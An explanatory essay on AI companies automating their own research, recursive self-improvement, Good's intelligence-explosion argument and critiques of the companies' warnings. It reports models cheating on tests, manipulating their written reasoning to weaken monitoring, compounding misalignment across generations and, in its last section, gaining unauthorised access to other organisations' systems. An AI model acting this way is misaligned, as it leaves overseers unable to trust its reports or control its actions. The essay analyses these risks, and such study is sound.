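# Building automated AI researchers while warning that recursive self-improvement is dangerous

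## What automated AI research is and why it is thought dangerous

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop AI, including choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, already do part of their research this way, and OpenAI aims to have what it calls an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies also warn that people could lose control of AI that can build its own successors. Whether pursuing this research is consistent with that warning depends a good deal on what the research involves and how much of it AI takes over.

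### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, engineers set up a huge network of adjustable numbers, and computers then repeat a simple step that shifts those numbers towards better answers. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

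AI research works out what to change before the next large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a loop in which researchers think up an improvement, write evaluations (tests of what a model can do), build the software to try the idea at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add whatever worked to the main run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a more detailed breakdown in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, which it admits is quite subjective.

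AI has advanced furthest in engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. AI is nearly as advanced at running well-specified experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52x figure itself.

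Automated researchers are weakest at choosing what to do. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. The best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. That result is easy to overread, because on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models came out ahead only about 20% of the time. OpenAI has data on coding agents, which are AI systems that work through a task on a computer by themselves. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what these agents write, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a harder test, in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results.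 The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research, mostly because they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks in *Automating AI Research* that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to. In Clark's view, most progress in the field comes from repeatedly scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a tireless but fairly unimaginative machine could still advance the field, though more slowly than an inventive one.

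### From coding assistant to full self-improvement

It helps to think of automation as a ladder on which people hand over more at each rung.

| Rung | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Writes and repairs pieces of code on request | Design the work and put the pieces together |
| Automated research intern | Carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Pick and specify the tasks, step in when they go astray, judge the results |
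| Automated AI researcher | Takes on larger research projects with less human input | Supervise, set priorities, decide what to scale or release |
| Full recursive self-improvement | Designs and builds its own successor | Nothing that the process needs, though they may still watch over it |

The names "research intern" and "automated AI researcher" are OpenAI's. A real company will be on more than one rung at once. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises a September 2026 paper, cites these figures.

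Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving AI, so that each generation helps to build a more capable one. Usage varies. Anthropic defines RSI as a system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, while OpenAI writes of "progress toward RSI" and reserves "full RSI" for the end point. On its own, the term can therefore cover anything from today's coding agents to a laboratory with no people in it, and people disagree about whether the danger begins only at full automation.

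Outside observers may get little warning before AI research is fully automated. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on a workshop of company researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They ranked research tasks by how hard they seemed to automate, from engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmark for the last two, and evidence of progress on those might appear only shortly before full automation.

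### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The worry is much older than the technology. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
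3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. The better machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good didn't state the reasoning behind step 3, which is that people designed the first such machine, so a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. He concluded that this machine would be the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The same paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, so calls to build such a machine have come with worries about controlling it from the start.

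The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Even if a machine could design a better one, the new machine might be only slightly better, or take a long time or many resources to build. Progress sustains itself if each round of improvement makes possible another at least as large. If the rounds get smaller, progress gradually stops, which Toner and colleagues call the "fizzle". They also describe a case that follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. For example, if machines did nine tenths of AI research instantly, the remaining tenth would still limit research to ten times its old pace. People might also keep discovering new kinds of work that only they can do. The workshop's participants disagreed about which of these to expect, and Toner and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle the question in advance,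 since each side can explain away the other's data.

The current argument assumes less than Good's did. Because software is easy to copy, it requires only a machine that can do a researcher's job, not one that beats everyone at everything. A few thousand people work on frontier AI today, and GovAI estimates that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper's signatories include Pachocki, Clark and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They too consider an intelligence explosion uncertain, and say that computing hardware, hard-to-automate work and diminishing returns could prevent it.

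### How research could slip out of human control

People lose control of AI systems when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down systems that act against their wishes. Fast progress leads to this only if alignment also fails. Alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what people intend and act on acceptable values. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where a system pursues the goal someone sets it, from value alignment, where it has principles that hold up when instructions are unclear or the situation is new, and a system may have the first without the second. He regards value alignment as the long-term problem, because training can cover only some of the situations a capable system will meet.

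One way humans could lose control of AI is if models pass their flaws on to their successors. Present models occasionally misbehave, partly because their training is imperfect. Clark notes that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to pass a test, and the training then rewards cheating. If such a model writes the training data and builds the tests for its successor, its flaws affect how the successor is trained. Anthropic worries that rare misalignments could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood with each generation. Some of the workshop's participants raised a more speculative version, in which a misaligned system deliberately steers the research towards its own goals.

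To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each generation stays aligned with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that twenty in a row stay aligned is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure. Clark does the same calculation for a method that is 99.9% accurate and gets about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

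The independence assumption leaves out most of what people disagree about. An aligned generation might be better at safety research than its makers and so make the next one safer. If the chance of failure halved each time, the figure for twenty generations would be about 0.96. But more capable systems may also be harder to align, and if the chance of failure grew by a tenth each time, the figure would drop to about 0.30. The generations might also share a training method with the same blind spot, in which case they would tend to all succeed or all fail. The calculation also leaves out what happens after a failure, which depends greatly on whether anyone notices. People who catch a misaligned model can discard it and start again, but a misaligned model that builds the next one may make the fault permanent.

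Faster research makes problems harder to notice, because testing a model and arguing about the results take time. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck as Claude produces more of it. At OpenAI, by mid-August 2026, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Companies could in principle wait for the reviewers, but Toner and colleagues expect competition to push them to automate as fast as they can, even where they dislike the effects. They add that the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell may widen, which would leave outsiders checking older models.

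Even with more time, people may stop understanding what they approve. A manager can sign off on a training run without being able to explain why it should be safe. OpenAI's main tool for checking how its models behave in new situations is to read the reasoning a model writes out on its way to an answer, and Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Clark fears that if AI systems also come to set much of the research agenda, people may lack the intuitions to follow how training has changed.

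None of this shows that loss of control is likely. The workshop's participants differed widely on that question, but they broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. Lermen (2026) reports that 20 of the 25 leading researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

A related danger does not require misalignment. If AI obediently does the work of thousands of experts, whoever gives the orders gains enormously. Pachocki warns of extreme concentration of power once "a few people operating a large computer" can do what used to take a large institution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligent AI, alongside takeover by the AI itself. The signatories of the September paper fear, in InfoCom's account, that a small lead could grow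 into a decisive advantage for one company or state, and that the mere prospect of this could set off an international conflict. Better alignment does not reduce this danger and might increase it, since an obedient system is more useful to a would-be autocrat.

### What the companies hope to gain

Automated AI research is attractive partly because the ability to do research might carry over to nearly everything else. Anthropic expects the skills of systems that can automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science, and names healthcare among the fields that could benefit. Pachocki hopes for new therapies and broad material abundance. OpenAI argues that automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence so that people worldwide can use it. It also wants to use the same systems to improve safety by working on alignment, helping to secure critical infrastructure and building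 defences against dangerous AI agents.

Some of these gains would arrive slowly even if the research went very fast. Toner and colleagues found disagreement over whether skill at AI research would transfer easily to other fields, many of which need their own data and long series of physical experiments. Anthropic concedes that no amount of intelligence can reveal today what a drug does over decades of use.

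## What the companies aim for and what they warn of

OpenAI has set a date for automating its own research, while Anthropic and Google mostly describe how far the automation has gone and predict where it will lead. A warning conflicts most with an announced goal, because the company chose that goal and could choose another. People often predict things they dread, so a forecast doesn't imply that the company wants the result. Descriptions of present work cover what a company is doing now, which may or may not lead to the outcome it fears. These categories overlap in practice, since a company that predicts what its own models will do next year is partly announcing its plans.

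Sorted by kind, the main statements from October 2025 to October 2026 look like this:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" (6 September 2026; Altman first gave the date in October 2025) | No date: the last step on its timeline, "Closing the loop", has the label "20XX?" (June 2026) | No date from Brin or Pichai, though Google DeepMind has a head of RSI work (October 2026) |
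| Forecast | AI may do "a significant fraction of our research" by March 2028 (mid-2026) | RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (June 2026) | "continued acceleration because of RSI" over twelve months (28 October 2026) |
| Present work | Has "an automated research intern" (6 September 2026) | "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves" (June 2026) | Starting to get on the "RSI treadmill" (14 October 2026) |
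| Warning | "We do not yet know how to safely get" to aligned, full RSI (6 September 2026) | Full RSI "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems" (June 2026) | Rates the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low for now (October 2026) |

### OpenAI's deadlines

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's two deadlines in October 2025, predicting an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a December 2025 blog post, described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

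In February 2023, before it set its deadlines, OpenAI said that it preferred a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, because that would be easier to make safe. A company can prefer a slower takeoff and still want an automated researcher, but it then needs some way to stop the researcher from running as fast as it can.

OpenAI has kept its March 2028 date but now describes a more modest goal for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the original goal as a fully autonomous research system. By mid-2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in a joint post only of an "internal belief" that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem with our own researchers". In September, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated researcher that works under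 human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) still describes the target as a system that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input or supervision.

One system could fit all of these descriptions, because a machine that runs whole projects can still have a supervisor. But they imply very different amounts of automation. If AI did 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028, that would arguably satisfy the mid-2026 wording but fall far short of full autonomy. OpenAI softened its forecast for March 2028 in the joint post, but Altman and Pachocki still list "Build an automated AI researcher" there as one of the company's three core goals. The Decoder leaves open whether OpenAI changed the forecast for technical or social reasons.

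Altman and Pachocki also wrote in the joint post that entirely automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", which is the line critics are most likely to quote. They were arguing against a society in which machines do all the work, and they gave people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing". An AI researcher that takes direction from people doesn't automate everything, so the line is not an admission that OpenAI's own goal is dangerous. It counts more heavily against full RSI, which would no longer need people to make any decisions. Altman and Pachocki expected AI research by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

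### Two posts on one day

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the research intern on time. The company had also set and defined this goal. Its definition includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have.

Much of the evidence OpenAI published is about how heavily its researchers use agents. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but an AI classifier decided what counted as a success, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

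OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday compares the time agents spend running with the time people spend working. Kahn presents it as more than three days of research output per human day, but the comparison gives little information about what either produces. eWeek more accurately treats it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics. This doesn't refute the announcement, since interns can need a lot of steering, but it does make the claim smaller than the job title suggests.

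OpenAI is more guarded about what comes after the automated researcher. It calls progress towards "aligned RSI" important for its mission, but adds that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI. It says that whether and how to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI admits that it does not yet know a safe way forward on full RSI, the next rung on the ladder of automation. It has set a deadline for the automated researcher but gives no date for full RSI.

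Pachocki, writing the same day, is blunter: "We focus OpenAI research towards RSI". He supports this focus because he believes a company cannot otherwise stay at the frontier. He also says OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but does not prioritize this because it sees RSI and automated alignment research as urgent. This is probably better evidence of the company's goal than any mission statement, because it shows what OpenAI gave up to pursue it.

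Pachocki stresses that he is not calling it "the right collective action" for the research community to greatly accelerate deep learning, especially in the short term. Someone in a stadium may think that everyone should sit down and still stand up because the row in front is standing. Pachocki can likewise consistently hold that the field as a whole should not accelerate sharply while OpenAI, taking the field as it is, works towards RSI. Much then depends on whether other developers really would keep accelerating.

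Based on internal results, Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into RSI. He does not give those results in the essay, so outsiders have to take the expectation largely on trust. He warns just as strongly, asking for "extreme caution". He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", though "much longer" leaves room for going at full speed a little longer.

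Pachocki's main argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, since it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI, and notes that Pachocki also wants laboratories to slow down. Pachocki seems aware of the difficulty. He writes that the need for defences must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he favours both steering the automated research towards safety and coordinating to slow it down when necessary.

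### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic writes about the same process mostly as a trend. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that RSI has not arrived and is not inevitable, and it doesn't name RSI as a company goal. It gives an unusually full account of how much work Anthropic already hands to Claude.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Claude's success rate on the most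 open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May, as judged by another copy of Claude.

Anthropic sketches three possible futures. In the first, the seemingly exponential trend levels off, perhaps because adding computing power and data doesn't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since it has not yet seen any capability it can measure level off. Even if the trend did stall, it would expect large changes. For example, in the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, so many that patching them became harder than finding them.

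In another future, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks this is probably where we are heading. The dangers it lists for this future come from people misusing the technology, such as governments monitoring whole populations or influence campaigns tailoring their manipulation to each person.

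The remaining future is full RSI, in which the supply of computing power sets the pace and people mostly oversee and check what Anthropic calls an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic says the outcome for alignment is among the things it is least certain about. The models might be good enough at research, and well enough aligned, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt if they could not. Or the rare faults of today's models could compound "until we lose control of them". Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build tools to tell which was happening.

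Anthropic predicts the middle future, but its warning about control applies to full RSI. The main difference between the two is research judgement, which Anthropic suspects may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. If so, the middle future might not last long. Axios quotes Clark as forecasting that AI systems could become able to build more capable successors on their own "in the near future".

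Describing automation as a trend also obscures some choices. Anthropic decides how much of its research to give to Claude, and that delegation is a large part of the trend it reports. It says that slowing the technology down would probably be good if that could work, and it expects that it would slow down itself if its rivals verifiably did the same. It is hard to call full RSI Anthropic's goal on this evidence, but it is fair to say that the company is knowingly doing work that, by its own account, could lead to it.

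### Google on the treadmill

Google's leaders have shown much less worry about RSI. In a podcast interview from 16 September 2026, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that a loop in which AI helps to build better AI was already beginning there, and suggested that other leading laboratories saw the same. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, which reports the interview, gives a small example of such a loop. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's total training time by about 1%.

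Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, went further in a video about the new model Gemini 4 Argon that Google released on 14 October, saying the company was starting to get on the "RSI treadmill". According to *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), he added that researchers and models now work side by side on the next version. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on RSI and on AI for science, wrote of a "flywheel" shifting into a higher gear once a team starts asking for more use of Argon instead of more chips. Since Google has made someone responsible for RSI, it is presumably trying to make progress on it, even if it has published no deadline.

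In its own safety report on Argon, however, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of code submissions that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test, and people remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

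Google DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. This is about 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. The report's assessment, however, is based largely on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists at the company.

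Brin and the safety report can both be right. If RSI means only that AI helps build the next AI, Google reached it as soon as Gemini began writing a useful share of the code. That doesn't settle whether research as a whole goes faster.

The safety report is harder to reconcile with what Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors on 28 October. He expected the next twelve months to bring "continued acceleration because of RSI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. "Continued" implies that RSI was already speeding things up, but two weeks earlier the safety report had found no such effect on research. Pichai may have had software engineering in mind. Teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors using Argon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. He may also have been thinking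 of Carbon, a newer model that he called a meaningful step up. But his remark is a forecast with no measurement behind it, and executives have every reason to sound optimistic on earnings calls.

Some staff at the companies expect much more than that, and soon. iXBT reports that the firm Gladstone AI interviewed specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a study in October, and that these specialists thought full-fledged RSI would begin within three to twelve months unless governments slowed it down. These are individuals' views, not company positions. They are also hard to compare with OpenAI's March 2028 target, because RSI could be said to "begin" at almost any stage in the automation of AI research.

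In its safety report, Google treats the acceleration of AI research by AI as a risk, which is the closest these statements come to a warning. It rates that risk as low for now, but this judgement is about Argon and may not hold for its successors. In an earlier interview, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, Brin said he could imagine Gemini reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that learns and applies knowledge across tasks much as people do) but could not see what would come next. He was admitting ignorance more than raising an alarm. Google is therefore less open to a charge of inconsistency than OpenAI, but only because it has said less about the danger, which is hardly a reason to trust it more.

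## The charge of inconsistency and its different versions

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how much of its research it hands to AI and warns where that could lead. OpenAI says much the same about itself across several posts. Many people think something is wrong with doing this work while warning about it, but they disagree about what, and some of their complaints contradict each other.

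### The argument in four steps

As an argument, the charge runs:

1. The company believes that automated AI research carries a serious risk of loss of control.
2. The company is working to bring that research about.
3. Nobody should knowingly help to create such a risk without a sufficient justification.
4. The company has given no sufficient justification.

If all four are true, the company is doing something it shouldn't.

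Steps (1) and (2) don't contradict each other. For a contradiction, the company would have to hold two beliefs that can't both be true, such as that the research is dangerous and that it is safe. Here the company believes the research is dangerous and does it anyway. People often act this way, sometimes for good reasons. A surgeon may think an operation has a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient and still operate, because the patient will almost certainly die without it.

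Nearly everyone accepts something like (3), so the dispute is mostly about (4) and how good a justification has to be. The surgeon's patient has agreed to the risk and stands to gain from it. A company that automates AI research could put billions of people at risk without their agreement, so it presumably needs a stronger reason than the surgeon. It also needs to give that reason in public, because outsiders can't tell whether a justification that depends on unpublished results is a bluff.

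Because (1) is about what the company believes, the charge could still hold even if RSI turned out to be harmless. Similarly, someone who points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, thinking the gun is loaded, has done something very wrong even if it is empty.

Critics use this material to accuse the companies of hypocrisy, insincerity or recklessness, and each accusation needs different parts of it:

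| | Hypocrisy | Insincerity | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) The company believes the risk is serious | Needs only that it says so | Doubts it | Needs it |
| (2) It is working towards the research | Needs it | Treats it as evidence against (1) | Needs it |
| (3) Such a risk requires a sufficient justification | Needs the company to profess it | Doesn't need it | Needs it |
| (4) The company has given none | Needs it, by the company's own standards | Doesn't need it | Needs it |
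| The danger is real | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Needs it to show that the work should stop |

### Hypocrisy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, made this complaint on X in June 2026. Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic's AI Pause Proposal* (2026) quotes his list of signs that a company might be trying to get itself nationalised: it compares its product to nuclear weapons, threatens half of white-collar jobs, warns that recursive self-improvement could end humanity, and then decides to "race ahead anyway". Sacks added, "In other words, you want the government to save us from… you." He didn't name Anthropic, but he was plainly referring to it.

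This accusation is the easiest to support because it requires little more than a gap between what Anthropic says and what it does. For the same reason, it doesn't establish much. Anthropic could close the gap by never mentioning loss of control again, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

Hypocrisy also takes more than a gap between words and conduct, because a hypocrite breaks a rule that he wants others to follow. An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company is not calling for a pause but wants its leading competitors to have systems in place that would allow one. If so, Anthropic isn't yet breaking any rule it has proposed. Someone who campaigns for a higher income tax while paying only the current rate isn't a hypocrite, but would become one by lobbying for a personal exemption. Anthropic would likewise become hypocritical if its main rivals verifiably slowed down and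 it carried on. Pachocki's defence of OpenAI is similar, since he separates what one company does from what the whole field should do.

### Insincerity

Anthropic's answer to Sacks leaves it more open to criticism from Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at New York University. Marcus suspects that Anthropic wants people to discuss a pause it never intends to take. In posts quoted by Business Insider, he called the proposal "an incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric — perfectly timed for the IPO", in which Anthropic would first sell shares to the public. He predicted that the company would hint at China, as always, and keep rushing ahead.

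ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* makes the same complaint about both companies. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, thinks they deliberately express concern to worried audiences and emphasize speed to investors while committing to nothing. It cites a CNN interview in which Clark, asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, began by saying that the company would keep building. A commenter on a forum copy of the piece objected that ControlAI had cut off Clark's answer, which went on to discuss slowing down. ControlAI's stronger point is that the companies' posts are vague about slowing down.

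Doubting that a company would pause is different from doubting that it sees a danger. A smoker who keeps promising to quit may sincerely fear lung cancer. Only doubts about whether the company sees a danger challenge step (1).

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus calls the company's post, to some degree, a "bait and switch". He says Anthropic tries to terrify people with talk of losing control, when all it has shown is faster coding "entirely under human control". He thinks AI that can do anything a person can do will need new ideas, which faster coding doesn't supply. Even so, he says people should consider the argument for slowing down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, is more dismissive in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He doesn't think Anthropic made "a genuine call to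 slow down", and he doesn't really see a cause for concern either. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do.

Eryk Salvaggio questions the idea of RSI more than anyone's honesty. Salvaggio argues that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The training rewards text that leads to right answers, so the model produces more text like it. Success at such tasks doesn't imply that a model is getting better at the other things it would need to improve itself, such as noticing that a line of research has failed. Salvaggio also worries that agents that all come from the same training lack the variety needed for a loop of improvement. Without new input, they could amplify the same noise until it distorts, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker.

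If Salvaggio is right, the companies may have made an honest mistake. They would still believe in the danger, so step (1) would stand, and critics would need other evidence to call them insincere. His objection is also strongest against a fully closed loop. Today's agents get new ideas from the people they work with and some outside information from experiments, which show whether a new training method improves a model's results. Salvaggio could fairly reply that those results cover only what somebody has found a way to test.

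Other critics think Anthropic issues warnings to restrict its competitors. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", that is, of trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld, suggested to Business Insider that this might work because officials turn first to the people who warned them, those people help shape the rules, and large companies can then afford the lawyers that small ones can't. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main threat to frontier models' profits. He argues that if the companies frighten everyone enough, the natural response will be to allow only "trusted developers".

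Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has rejected this charge more than once. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he rebutted Sacks in October 2025, when the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a more detailed answer from August 2026, in which Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models.

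This is a decent answer to Gibbs, who worries about small companies' legal costs. It works less well against Garicano, because an open-weight model good enough to threaten Anthropic's profits might well be good enough to fall under the rules. Amodei says he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks, which might satisfy Garicano if the rules leave enough room.

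### What a commercial motive can show

Anthropic's timing made people suspicious, because a company that says its AI may soon improve itself is also telling investors that its product could be very valuable. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company published *When AI builds itself* about a week after confidentially filing for its share offering, and shortly after a $965 billion valuation made it the most valuable AI laboratory. By November it was aiming for $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio.

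But Anthropic was issuing warnings well before it filed. Sacks had accused it of fear-mongering eight months earlier. A wish to excite investors also doesn't explain very well why the company would bring up loss of control, since rapid progress alone would be a better advertisement. Some critics even think the warnings are bad for business. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was making business harder for AI companies by fuelling public hostility to AI. That hostility would hurt the whole industry, however, while Anthropic might get most of the benefit from favourable rules, so regulatory capture remains a possible explanation.

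A profit motive for issuing a warning weakens the warning as evidence of what a company believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks it 50% likely that a company privately regards recursive self-improvement as dangerous, and that a worried company would issue a public warning 90% of the time. If an unworried company would issue one only 30% of the time, hearing a warning should raise the outsider's estimate to 75%. If the prospect of profit would lead an unworried company to issue one 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 53%. The warning is then very weak evidence that the company is worried, but it would be evidence that the company is unworried only if unworried companies issued warnings more often than worried ones.

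Whether RSI is dangerous is a separate question. Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, said the risk "might be real" but called it very convenient for a market leader to want to freeze the status quo. People without shares in Anthropic have given reasons to worry about self-improving machines since at least Good's 1965 paper, and readers can judge those reasons without trusting the company. Some of the company's fiercest opponents accept part of the case for concern. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a review of the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, notes that the podcast attacked Anthropic while repeatedly agreeing that existential risk from AI is real.

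Anthropic's critics also have possible motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the idea that safety talk is just a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors may do better if governments don't regulate AI. Such financial interests, including Anthropic's in its share offering, don't show that either side is wrong.

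Outsiders would learn more from a sacrifice than from another warning. It would have to be a sacrifice that a company would be unlikely to make unless it believed in the danger, and that it couldn't easily recoup in publicity. Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. That probably cost it sales, but saying that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a potentially very costly commitment to hold off training any system whose safeguards it couldn't vouch for beforehand.

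Both companies stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, judged OpenAI's pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's pause. Both pauses took time that a company in a race would rather not lose. Still, a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same after a hack, so the pauses are weaker evidence of worry about recursive self-improvement in particular. Stronger evidence would be a company accepting a limit on how much of its research AI may do, letting outsiders check it, and keeping to it while a rival pulled ahead.

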